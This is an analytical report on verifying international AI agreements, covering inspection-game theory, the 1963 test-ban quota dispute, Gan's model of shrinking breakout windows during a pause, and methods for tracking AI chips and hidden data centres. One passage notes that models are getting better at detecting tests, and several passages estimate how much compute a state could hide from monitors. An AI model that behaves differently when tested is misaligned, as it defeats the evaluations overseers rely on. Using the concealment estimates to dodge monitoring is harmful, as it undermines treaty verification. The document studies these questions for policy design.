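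Suppose a monitor has one inspection to use over three periods, and a party that cheats would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding. The monitor's best schedule is a 25% chance of inspecting in the first period, 25% in the second, and 50% in the third. A party that wants to cheat once can wait for the inspection and then cheat if any periods remain, so it succeeds half the time. As a possible remedy, von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency of inspections, chosen by a public random device, instead of a fixed number of inspections.

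### Do people behave as the inspection game predicts?

In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) tested the paradox with 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Some players could steal money from each other, and others could pay to inspect them. A theft gained the thief 5 points, and the penalty was 6 points in one condition and 25 in the other. In theory, the higher penalty should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left thefts at 50%.

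In fact, inspectors reduced their efforts by less than the theory predicts, and thieves stole less often. Rauhut and Junker conclude that penalties deter because people are not the perfect strategists the model assumes. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009), which uses data from 196 participants, adds that people learn only slowly in such situations. A government has analysts who can work out a strategy, but it will rarely get the thirty rounds of practice these players had, so it's hard to tell which result would carry over.

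Ishikawa and Fontanari reach a similar conclusion from simulations in which 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors copied whichever of their peers were doing better. Crime and inspection rose and fell in cycles until chance fluctuations eliminated one of the strategies. Crime nearly always disappeared when penalties were very high and, surprisingly, also when they were barely above the gain from a crime. Medium penalties were the least effective. When inspectors were extremely scarce, the size of the penalty made no difference. An AI agreement would have a handful of parties instead of a thousand imitators, so these results are weaker evidence about treaties than about ordinary policing.

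### False alarms and clean reports

A monitor can also accuse a party that has complied. Let α be the probability of such a false alarm and F its cost to the innocent party. Complying is then worth C − αF, and the deterrence condition becomes

q ≥ (T − C + αF) / (T − R).

Suppose that C = 3, T = 4 and R = 2, and that false alarms have a probability of 0.2. If each false alarm ends the agreement, so that F is 1, the detection probability needed rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If a quick investigation clears the party and F is only 0.1, it rises to 0.51. False alarms weaken deterrence because they make honesty less rewarding, but a fair appeals procedure can undo most of this effect. They also make an agreement less attractive to join.

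The monitor can usually reduce false alarms only by missing more violations, since both depend on how much evidence it requires before raising an alarm. In Avenhaus's model, a monitor that was sure the monitored party was complying would stop verifying to avoid the embarrassment of a false accusation, so steady compliance is not an equilibrium. Avenhaus shows that it becomes one if the monitor always verifies and announces in advance the false-alarm rate it will accept.

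Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, find a related effect in a game between an AI model that answers questions and a second model that audits it. The error rate rises when the auditor faces a penalty for challenging sound answers. With an audit cost of 1 and a reward of 5 for each error caught, their formula gives an error rate of 20% without this penalty and 33% with a penalty of 1.

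Most alarms may be false even when the monitor is good. Avenhaus and Canty (1996) point out in *Inspector Leadership* that inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases. If two of 100 data centres are in violation, a monitor that catches 90% of violations and wrongly accuses 5% of compliant sites will raise an average of 1.8 correct alarms and 4.9 false ones, so a government that treated every alarm as proof of cheating would usually be wrong.

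A clean inspection report is also weaker evidence of compliance than it looks. Suppose a government puts the chance that its rival is complying at 0.6, and inspectors who had a 50% chance of detecting any violation find nothing. By Bayes' rule, the government should raise its estimate to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 0.75, which is above the two-thirds threshold in the trust dilemma. A second, independent search would raise it to 0.86, and further searches would bring it closer to 1 without reaching it. Real searches add less than this, because a rival that hid its programme well enough to escape the first search has probably hidden it from the second too.

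### Three inspections or seven

Negotiators faced all these difficulties in 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic stations could record underground shocks, but analysts could not always tell an explosion from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some unidentified events. The Soviet Union saw the visits as a cover for espionage.

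The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union tried a moratorium on nuclear testing without inspections. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) recounts that it held for nearly three years, despite doubts about verification, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The Soviet Union announced its decision publicly, so better detection would not have prevented the resumption.

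Both sides changed their proposed number of annual inspections several times. In August 1960 the Soviet Union proposed three and the United States suggested 20, and in November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew the idea, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, by the US negotiator Arthur Dean (1963), describes an American rule of one inspection for every five unidentified events, which meant 12 inspections if the Soviet estimate of no more than 60 such events a year was right. Dean later spoke of eight to ten. Soviet officials believed he had offered far fewer, and in December 1962 Khrushchev accepted an offer that Dean denied making. By April 1963 the Americans were asking for seven, and the Soviet Union would accept only two or three.

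Suppose that secret tests are among 60 unidentified events, that inspectors choose sites at random, and that they always recognise a test site when they visit one. The chance of catching at least one test in a year is then roughly as follows.

| Secret tests in the year | 3 inspections | 7 inspections | 12 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 12% | 20% |
| 5 | 23% | 47% | 69% |
| 10 | 43% | 74% | 91% |

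If a cheat needs ten tests to gain anything, and an even chance of detection deters it, seven inspections are enough and three are not. If a single test is worth having, neither three nor seven is nearly enough. In practice, inspectors would do better than this by choosing the most suspicious sites. Dean thought a small quota was worth even less than it seemed, because the United States could never risk using its last inspection. He told the Soviet side that with two or three a year, "there would really only be one". In von Stengel's model, too, cheating begins when the quota runs out.

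American officials disagreed about how much a secret test could achieve. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency expected undetected tests to be small and unlikely to affect the strategic balance, according to its history of the talks (1968). The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied in 1965 that tests too small to detect could still yield significant results. They added that a few inspections would make little difference, since nobody would ask to inspect a test that no instrument had detected. Such a test is not among the 60 events in the table, so even 60 inspections would miss it.

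Technology narrowed the gap but did not produce an agreement. By July 1965 the agency calculated that three inspections a year would detect as much as seven would have in 1963, but by then the Soviet Union had withdrawn its offer and was refusing all inspections. Better detection could even weaken the American case. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records a 1963 meeting at which the Soviet diplomat Fedorenko argued that the Americans had halved their quota because the earlier figure had no foundation.

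The treaty that the three powers signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for on-site inspections. The negotiators had limited the treaty to what each side could verify from outside the other's territory.

In 1965 the agency proposed a way to extend the ban underground without a quota. A state could ask another to explain a suspicious event, demand an inspection if the explanation was inadequate, and leave the treaty if the other refused. An accused state could also invite international inspectors to clear its name if the alarm was false. The other parties would have learned something from a refusal, though the procedure would not have proved that nothing had happened.

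Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that the figures three and seven were both political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and expects the same dispute over AI. Daley's example is a US–China agreement to declare every training run above a certain size. The parties would have to decide how large a hidden run the monitor must be able to find, how reliably and how soon. Opponents could treat any conceivable way of evading detection as proof that the agreement was unverifiable. Daley therefore wants technical experts to test possible monitoring systems jointly, against threats agreed beforehand, before governments commit to a number.

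## Whether a violation is found in time

An inspector who discovers a secret AI programme only after it has gained a decisive lead can no longer help the side that complied. Inspectors therefore have to detect a breakout within the response window, the time between its start and the point when responding no longer helps.

Nuclear inspectors also need to find violations in time. A state that diverts uranium or plutonium needs time to turn it into parts for a bomb, so the International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect a diversion within roughly that time, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. To be safe, the agency assumes that the state already has every secret facility it needs, has tested its processes and has built the rest of the device.

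An AI agreement might not be able to rely on a fixed deadline like this, because a breakout could become faster even while everyone is complying. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) works out how long the response window would be during a pause between two AI powers, how quickly it would shrink, and when it would become too short to support an agreement.

### How long a follower takes to catch up

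Gan's model has a leader and a follower. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up knowledge from the leader, for example by copying its algorithms or training on its models' outputs. In the simplest version, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount of progress, a, each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap remains. If the leader halts when the gap is G, the follower catches up after

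ln(1 + u) / δ months, where u = δG / a.

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and u is the ratio of diffusion's contribution to progress to that of the follower's own research when the leader halts.

Suppose the gap is 100 units, and each month the follower's research adds 3.4 units and diffusion closes 13.2% of the remaining gap. The follower gains 16.6 units in the first month, and at that speed it would catch up in six months. But once the gap is down to 50 units, diffusion adds only 6.6 units a month, and near the end almost all of the follower's gain comes from its own research. The formula, with u at about 3.9, gives 12 months, so a halted leader with a six-month lead has about twice that long before the follower catches up.

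Gan chose these two durations to fit the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the US lead over China at four to eight months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Nobody has measured the share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion, so Gan infers it from those two judgments, and the result is sensitive to them. With a catch-up time of 12 months, a four-month lead implies a share of 94%, and an eight-month lead implies 58%. In the full model, where research speeds up as AI improves, diffusion supplies 81% at the start.

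A leader that paused alone would have to resume within 12 months to stay ahead. If both countries pause, neither catches up, so the pause can last longer. Gan simulates the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause by the leader alone reduces the chance to 29%, a mutual pause of the same length to 27%, and a mutual pause of 24 months to 7%.

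The last figure depends on the optimistic assumption that the first country to finish can somehow end the danger from the other's programme. If that programme stays dangerous until it finishes too, a 24-month mutual pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

### Why the response window shrinks

During a mutual pause, both countries stop improving their models but keep acquiring chips. Gan assumes that installed computing power doubles every six months and that research needs four times as much computing power to go twice as fast. Each country's potential research speed therefore doubles every year.

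A follower that cheats after a year of compliance starts from the same capability as one that cheats on the first day, but its own research goes twice as fast, so it catches up in 8.6 months instead of 12. If it cheats after two years, it catches up in 5.74 months. Catch-up time falls more slowly than research capacity grows because diffusion, which accounts for much of the follower's progress early in a breakout, doesn't depend on the follower's chips.

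The gap between the two countries' best models would look the same throughout the pause. A treaty that required detection within a year would be adequate at the start but would later fail. If the follower cheated in month 12 and inspectors found out ten months later, the inspectors would have met the deadline, but the follower would have overtaken the leader more than a month before they found out. The leader also needs time to restart its programme, so detection and restarting together have to take less time than catching up.

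### What deterrence requires and what governments will pay

Gan includes this window in a game about voluntary agreement. The leader proposes a monitoring intensity, m, the average number of times a month that monitors would uncover a secret programme. If the follower refuses, the countries race. If it accepts, each country pays ηm, where η is the cost of one unit of monitoring, and then chooses whether to pause or secretly advance. Discoveries come at random, so the chance of at least one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw).

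To deter cheating, that chance must be at least (T − C) / (T − R), the threshold from the basic deterrence condition. Solving for m gives

m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln((T − R) / (C − R)).

The symbol ξ stands for the temptation to break out. If the window halves, monitors have to work at twice the intensity to offset the same temptation.

The countries also have to be willing to pay. A country that signs and complies gets C − ηm, and one that refuses gets R, so it will sign only if

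m ≤ (C − R) / η.

An agreement is possible only while some value of m satisfies both conditions for both countries. Effective monitoring can therefore be technically possible but cost the countries funding it more than the agreement is worth to them.

In Gan's example, each country values survival at 1 and full control over the new technology at a further 4. It expects half the control if both countries pause or both race, and all of it if it alone advances. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs are then

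- C = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- T = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
- R = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cheats successfully gains 0.7 compared with complying, while one who is caught loses 1.5. Deterrence therefore requires monitors to catch only 32% of breakouts within the 12-month window. That corresponds to a ξ of ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, and a detection rate m of 0.032 per month. At that rate, a secret programme would go undiscovered for 31 months on average.

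Gan sets η at 27, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The two limits meet when the window is 6.9 months long. Catch-up time shrinks to that length after 18.9 months, and from then on the countries would rather race than accept enough monitoring.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time in months | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff from complying, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
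| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing pays 1.0, so by month 24 both countries do better without the agreement.

A government might find 32% alarmingly low, since a rival that tried to break out would succeed about two times in three. Cutting the rival's chance of success to 10% with a 12-month window would require an m of 0.19, which would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. Even at the start of the pause, the most monitoring that both countries would pay for catches just 49% of breakouts in time. The agreement in this example therefore relies on nobody wanting to cheat, because the monitors couldn't stop most attempts.

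### Making an agreement last longer

If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8 of Gan's planned 36-month pause. After that, the pause would end before a new breakout could succeed, so the game no longer applies. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries wouldn't sign at all.

The 18.9-month figure applies if the leader can restart its programme as soon as a violation is discovered. If restarting takes one month, the agreement lasts until month 14.8, and if it takes two, until month 10.9. A government could extend the agreement by several months by keeping staff, data and plans ready for a restart, though its rival might mistake those preparations for a breakout.

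The countries could also agree to do the same amount of safety research and let monitors verify it. In Gan's model, the follower normally learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If it matched the leader's research during a 36-month mutual pause, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same proportional cut, about a third, to the 10% risk in the game. This raises the payoff from cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6, so cheating is less tempting and each country will spend more on monitoring. A window of 5.4 months becomes long enough, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

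Slowing diffusion would lengthen the window. Halving the rate of diffusion raises the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9 months, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5. Better security against theft could therefore help the leader more than moderate restrictions on the follower's chips, although Gan doesn't estimate what either would cost.

None of these measures limits the growth in computing power, which Gan takes as given. If a treaty also froze the number of installed chips, the follower's research capacity would stop growing and the window would stop shrinking. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 LessWrong post, similarly proposes setting the limits of a pause according to how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to reach dangerous capabilities. The proposal is based on the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at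 least a year away from a bomb. If someone leaked a more efficient algorithm, the authority in charge would lower the permitted capability level or the number of chips anyone could hold.

The post recommends a breakout time of two to three years, because a breakout time estimated at three years might really be one, and institutions need about a year to react. But its author thought that AI capable of fully automating its own improvement was only one or two years away. Meeting the target would therefore require reversing some AI progress, and the author suggests destroying the weights (the learned parameters) of some of the strongest existing models, including GPT-6. A government would find that much harder to accept than a freeze. It would also have to believe that its rival hadn't kept a copy.

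Chips that accumulate during a pause also affect the risk afterwards. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, shows that a developer resuming with more computing power passes through each later level of capability faster, and so is exposed to its dangers for less time. In the paper's example, this effect means that a pause lowers the total risk if it begins before month 12.8 of the full-speed period, and raises it if it begins later. The result assumes that the danger of advancing rises only in proportion to speed. People who worry about stockpiled computing power think a sudden surge could be much more dangerous than that.

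### Rivals of nearly equal strength

In the main example, the follower has much less computing power of its own. Gan also considers followers that are still six months behind but depend less on diffusion.

| Follower | Catch-up time at the start, in months | Last month the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Gets 61% from diffusion | 9.1 | 8.0 |
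| Gets 41% from diffusion | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Keeps pace entirely through its own research | 6.0 | Never |
| Has as much computing power as the leader, and no diffusion | 4.4 | Never |

A follower that relies on its own research doesn't slow down as it approaches the leader, and it benefits fully from every additional chip. If it has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up so quickly that deterrence takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible even in that case, since a window of 3.45 months would be enough.

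If the two countries are equal in capability as well, a cheat moves ahead on the first day. No monitor could prevent that, so the outcome depends on how big a lead has to be before it is decisive. Suppose it has to equal the progress that a country makes in the first 12 months of full-speed development. A secret programme that starts in month d of the pause, with research capacity doubling every year, then needs

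12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12)) months.

The window is 12 months at the start, 7.0 after a year and 3.9 after two. The agreement can last until month 12.4. If the lead only has to equal six months of progress, the window is too short from the start. If the lead has to equal the whole 18 months, the agreement can last until month 22.8.

The leader might cheat too. In the main example, Gan fixes the follower's response time at 12 months. If that time also shrinks as chips accumulate, and 12 months of progress is again decisive, it becomes the tighter constraint and the agreement lasts until month 12.4 in this case too.

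If the leader expects to win 55% of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower has less to gain from cooperating and more to gain from a secret breakout, and the last month falls from 18.9 to 10.8. If the leader expects 45%, the last month rises to 25.7. An agreement that leaves the weaker country with a larger share of the benefits may therefore last longer, even from the leader's point of view.

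### Whether a government would resume the race

In Gan's game, a government that discovers a violation responds by restarting development, but only if racing (R) is better for it than waiting while the rival advances (S). In the example, racing recovers half the control over the technology, which is worth 1.2 after allowing for the risk of catastrophe. Additional development reduces the government's payoff by 0.6, and additional danger to the country's survival reduces it by 0.2. The gain is larger than these losses combined, so the threat to restart is credible.

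But the risk of catastrophe in a race is 40% in the example and 80% in Gan's simulation. At 80%, recovering half the control is worth only 0.4, which is less than the development cost, so the leader would rather keep waiting. A follower that understood this would have nothing to fear from discovery, and no amount of monitoring would deter it.

Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so in the simulation the threat to race in response to cheating becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the baseline monitoring cost, the agreement can hold only until month 10.4. For the first six months, the countries would need another way to punish cheating, such as trade sanctions, or enough trust to do without one.

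Lower risks cause the opposite problem. If full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the threat to restart is credible from the first day. But the countries gain so little from a pause that they will spend hardly anything on monitoring it. The agreement lasts until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

Gan's result for high risks also depends on the follower still wanting to cheat. If a mutual pause carries a 2.3% risk, as in the simulation, C is about 2.7 under the same values and costs. Advancing alone is worth more than C only if it carries a risk of catastrophe below about 29%. A follower that thought the risk was higher would comply without any threat, because it would be in the kind of trust dilemma that *The Manhattan Trap* describes. Gan rules this case out by assuming a prisoner's dilemma. The gap in deterrence is therefore most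 worrying if the leader fears a race but the follower thinks it could advance safely alone.

### How firm the dates are

Gan gets a threshold of 32% only by choosing the payoffs, and says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. Nuclear inspectors make no comparable calculation. The IAEA expects better detection to deter more, but calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable".

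A different choice can change the result considerably. If each country values control at 8 instead of 4, C becomes 4.3, T becomes 6.4 and R becomes 2.2. The countries then gain more from cooperating and will pay for more monitoring, but cheating is also more tempting, and monitors have to catch half of all breakouts in time. The shortest workable window rises to 8.9 months, and the agreement ends at about month 11.

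The length of the takeoff matters much less. When Gan doubles it from 18 months to 36, the last month moves only from 18.9 to 19.1. The general conclusion that the window shrinks if computing power keeps growing is also more reliable than any particular date, because it doesn't depend on the payoffs.

Gan assumes that every finding is true and public, so nobody disputes the evidence or faces a false accusation. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that a false alarm ends the pause while both countries are complying. Cooperation is then worth 2.35 instead of 2.5. If nothing else changes, the workable window rises to 9.8 months, and the agreement ends at about month 8. A fairly small error rate therefore shortens the agreement more than a two-month delay in restarting does.

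The monitoring cost in Gan's game covers only resources such as staff and equipment. It leaves out the security a country can lose when inspections reveal its secrets. If that loss raised the full cost per unit from 27 to more than 47, the countries wouldn't sign even with a 12-month window.

Perhaps the most questionable assumption is that the follower wins as soon as it passes the frozen leader. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day while the leader waits out all 36 months overtakes it. But the follower then has nobody ahead to learn from, and its own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final capability level first, in month 39.6. A breakout by this follower is therefore decisive only if it can use its temporary lead for something lasting, such as a cyberattack or a military advantage. If only finishing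 first matters, the follower has little reason to break out.

Even when every condition holds, the agreement isn't guaranteed, because racing by both countries is still an equilibrium after they sign. Countries that choose the cheapest sufficient monitoring are exactly indifferent between complying and cheating. Paying for a safety margin would bring the last month forward.

### How much of a lead a cheat can gain

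In Gan's game, a discovery on the last day of the window restores an even race and a discovery one day later is useless. Real races are probably less abrupt, and a cheat would gain a little with every month that it went unnoticed. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use a simpler model that allows for this. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and ask how likely a country would have to be to win the race if it defected first. Breaking the agreement is unattractive when

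(value of winning) × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (chance of winning after defecting first) < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, a country would need at least a 74% chance of winning before it wanted to defect. Suppose its chance is 50% in an even race and rises by three percentage points for every month it cheats undetected. Monitors would then have eight months to find the violation.

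The threshold depends heavily on the value of winning. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%, and monitors would have about two months. Aarne and Petrie also treat losing the race as no better than a catastrophe, though they acknowledge most states would prefer defeat by a rival to destruction by AI. If losing is worth 0.4 instead of 0, the 74% threshold falls to about 65%, because a state loses less when its gamble fails.

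A country that is ahead may not want to join. With an 80% chance of winning and a prize of 1.5, it prefers an agreement only if it believes a race has more than about a 17% chance of catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker country could offer concessions to make joining more attractive. But in Gan's model, the weaker country may be the reluctant one, because it has less to gain from cooperating when the leader expects to win most of the control. Negotiators would need to know which country was closer to refusing before deciding who should make concessions.

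Aarne and Petrie use their model to compare two roles for a proposed secure processor that would be attached to each AI chip. In a verification-based agreement, the processor provides evidence about what the chip has computed, and governments decide how to respond. In a ruleset-based agreement, the processor automatically blocks forbidden computations, and no party can change the rules without the others' consent.

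Aarne and Petrie think the verification-based agreement would probably be more stable than automatic enforcement, even though automatic enforcement seems safer. If one country breaks the verification-based agreement, the other can immediately use its own chips without restrictions, so the first gains little. Under an automatically enforced ruleset, a country that secretly found a way around the restrictions could use all its chips, while its rival's would stay locked until the rival found its own way around them. In Gan's terms, this is a longer delay in restarting, and in the main example a two-month delay shortens the agreement by eight months.

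The freedom to respond quickly carries a risk, because both countries would still have large numbers of unrestricted chips and could begin a very fast and dangerous race if the agreement broke down. Aarne and Petrie note that fear of such a race might discourage cheating. Their preference for verification would change if a country could gain a decisive advantage by breaking the rules for only a few hours, because no government could respond in time. In April 2025 they didn't consider such an advantage particularly plausible.

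## What monitors can observe and what may stay hidden

The detection probability, q, has so far been a number an analyst chooses. A real monitor has a different q for each kind of violation. It would probably notice a forbidden training run that filled a declared data centre, but could easily miss a few dozen chips in an undeclared building.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the monitor's work into four tasks.

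| What the monitor has to establish | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| Developers used declared computing as they claim | A developer reports a training run as ordinary customer traffic |
| Declared models, data and code have the required properties | A model goes into wide use after failing a required safety test |
| Known data centres are fully accounted for | A developer leaves some of a data centre's work out of its reports |
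| No hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips exist | A state trains a model at a secret site |

For everything in the table except hidden data centres, the monitor knows where the equipment is and can ask to see it. It has to search for hidden data centres without knowing whether they exist. Baker and colleagues consider only work that uses thousands of AI chips for months, which covers frontier training but not small experiments.

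### Checking declared computing

Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips that could log their activity, network taps that record data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. They think any one of the six could eventually verify compliance by itself.

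Governments could soon start using the methods that depend on people, because these need no new technology, but their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical methods until engineers have solved a long list of problems. Researchers have begun testing some of these methods against evasion. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Tajdari, 2026) tests over five adversarial rounds whether physical signals that chips already report can reveal training, without access to the model or its data.

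Several weak methods can add up to a strong one if they fail independently. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, together they would have a 66% chance. Adding three technical methods of the same quality would raise this to 88%. But if a violation involved only a small and loyal group, all three human sources might fail for the same reason, and their combined chance could be close to 30%.

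A monitor can also check a developer's work without collecting its secrets. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes network taps that record what the chips are doing. The developer keeps the recordings and gives the monitor only a signed code computed from them. If anyone altered the recordings, the code would no longer match. Later, the monitor picks some recordings at random, and the developer must submit them to a secure system for evaluation.

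Checking a random sample of recordings works well against large violations. Suppose the monitor checks one recording in a thousand and always recognises a false one. It has a 63% chance of catching a developer that falsifies 1,000 recordings, and a more than 99% chance if 5,000 are false. A long training run would produce many recordings, so the monitor would need to check only a small share. This assumes that the taps miss nothing.

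The monitor can check whether a developer has declared all of a data centre's work by comparing the declared work with the total implied by power meters and other sensors. The precision of the sensors limits this method. If they can be wrong by 5%, the work of 5,000 chips in a data centre with 100,000 could go unreported without a clear discrepancy.

Establishing what a model can do is harder. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes test results on a system's capabilities and tendencies among the claims that verification could cover. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that no current test can establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, and that models are getting better at detecting tests. A monitor could therefore confirm that a model passed the required test and still not know whether the model was safe.

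### Using access in place of technology

An inspector can see that a machine is switched off without understanding what it would have computed. The 2025 draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues relies on this. Under Article VII, if the treaty's international agency finds that current methods can't show what a group of chips is doing, the owner must power them off. Inspectors then keep checking that the chips stay off, in person or by other approved means.

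The agency could also limit the connections between chips. Training a large model usually requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does, so a data centre with slow enough connections could run existing models but would struggle to train new ones.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that a monitor with continuous physical access could prevent violations at declared sites even with today's technology. Better technology would let owners keep using their chips for permitted work, which would make governments more willing to join. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Plan A author Daniel Kokotajlo, the initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and might add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

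Governments have accepted similar access before. Scher notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power, so it offers little evidence of how a government would react to a surprise inspection of its most valuable AI laboratory.

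### Counting the world's chips

Finding one secret data centre proves that such sites exist, but no single observation can rule them out. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calls this an "asymmetric burden of proof". One way to limit the problem is to count all the chips that factories have made and subtract those whose owners are known.

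Koopmanschap and Barten use data from the research organisation Epoch AI to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

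A monitor may know who owns a chip but not where it is. Epoch's survey of large data centres located only 15% of the chips, though it relied entirely on public information and covered only sites it could confirm that way. An agreement that required owners to declare their chips would give the monitor much more information, and intelligence agencies may already know more.

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If the monitor tracked every chip from the factory onward, a party that cheated would have to rely mainly on chips it had hidden before the agreement began.

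Past enforcement shows how much can go unnoticed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 despite US export controls, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting document nearly 300,000, which is less than half of the median estimate and less than a fifth of the highest. Treaty monitoring could differ, however, because the smuggled chips may be in ordinary commercial use and the export controls were not a treaty with inspectors and mandatory declarations.

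### How size affects detection

A large data centre is visible from space, mainly because of its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite-image classifier that found every data centre in its sample with a capacity above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and missed all four below that size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a facility with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

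The effect on an agreement depends on how much training it allows. Four of the proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison prohibit training runs above a set limit, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues is at the strict end of this range. The table shows how long a facility would take to reach each limit if every H100-equivalent performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

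| H100-equivalents | Detection if nobody tries to hide the site | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Reliable | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | Mostly reliable | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Much harder | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | No visible sign | 9.5 months | Nearly 800 years |

Under the looser limit, the monitor mainly has to find very large sites, which are the easiest to detect, whereas a facility that satellites would probably miss could exceed the stricter limit within a month. A stricter agreement may reduce the danger more if everyone complies, but its monitor will have a lower q. Koopmanschap and Barten add that better algorithms keep reducing the computing that dangerous capabilities require, so an agreement would have to lower its limit over time and its monitor would have to look for ever smaller sites.

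Koopmanschap and Barten think we can't rule out that a state could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They stress that this is very uncertain. The 10,000 figure for unhidden sites is also tentative, because it rests on one analysis of public images and an intelligence agency might be able to find smaller sites.

Spreading training across ordinary devices would be no easier to keep secret. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful decentralised training run reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale and still used specialised AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers.

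### How much a prepared state could hide

Plan A also estimates how much computing China could secretly divert if it prepared for a year before an agreement. The 80% confidence interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing. The estimate assumes that China carries out the diversion competently, that the United States competently enforces the plan's policies, and that the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation, though American officials might still strongly suspect one.

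In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, the covert programme has about 500,000 of some 200 million H100-equivalents, or 0.25%. The full interval would correspond to between 200,000 and 2.8 million. A programme of 500,000 would need five sites of 100,000 or fifty of 10,000, and each site gives the monitor another chance to find part of the programme. With fifty sites and an independent 5% chance of discovering each one, the monitor would have a 92% chance of discovering at least one.

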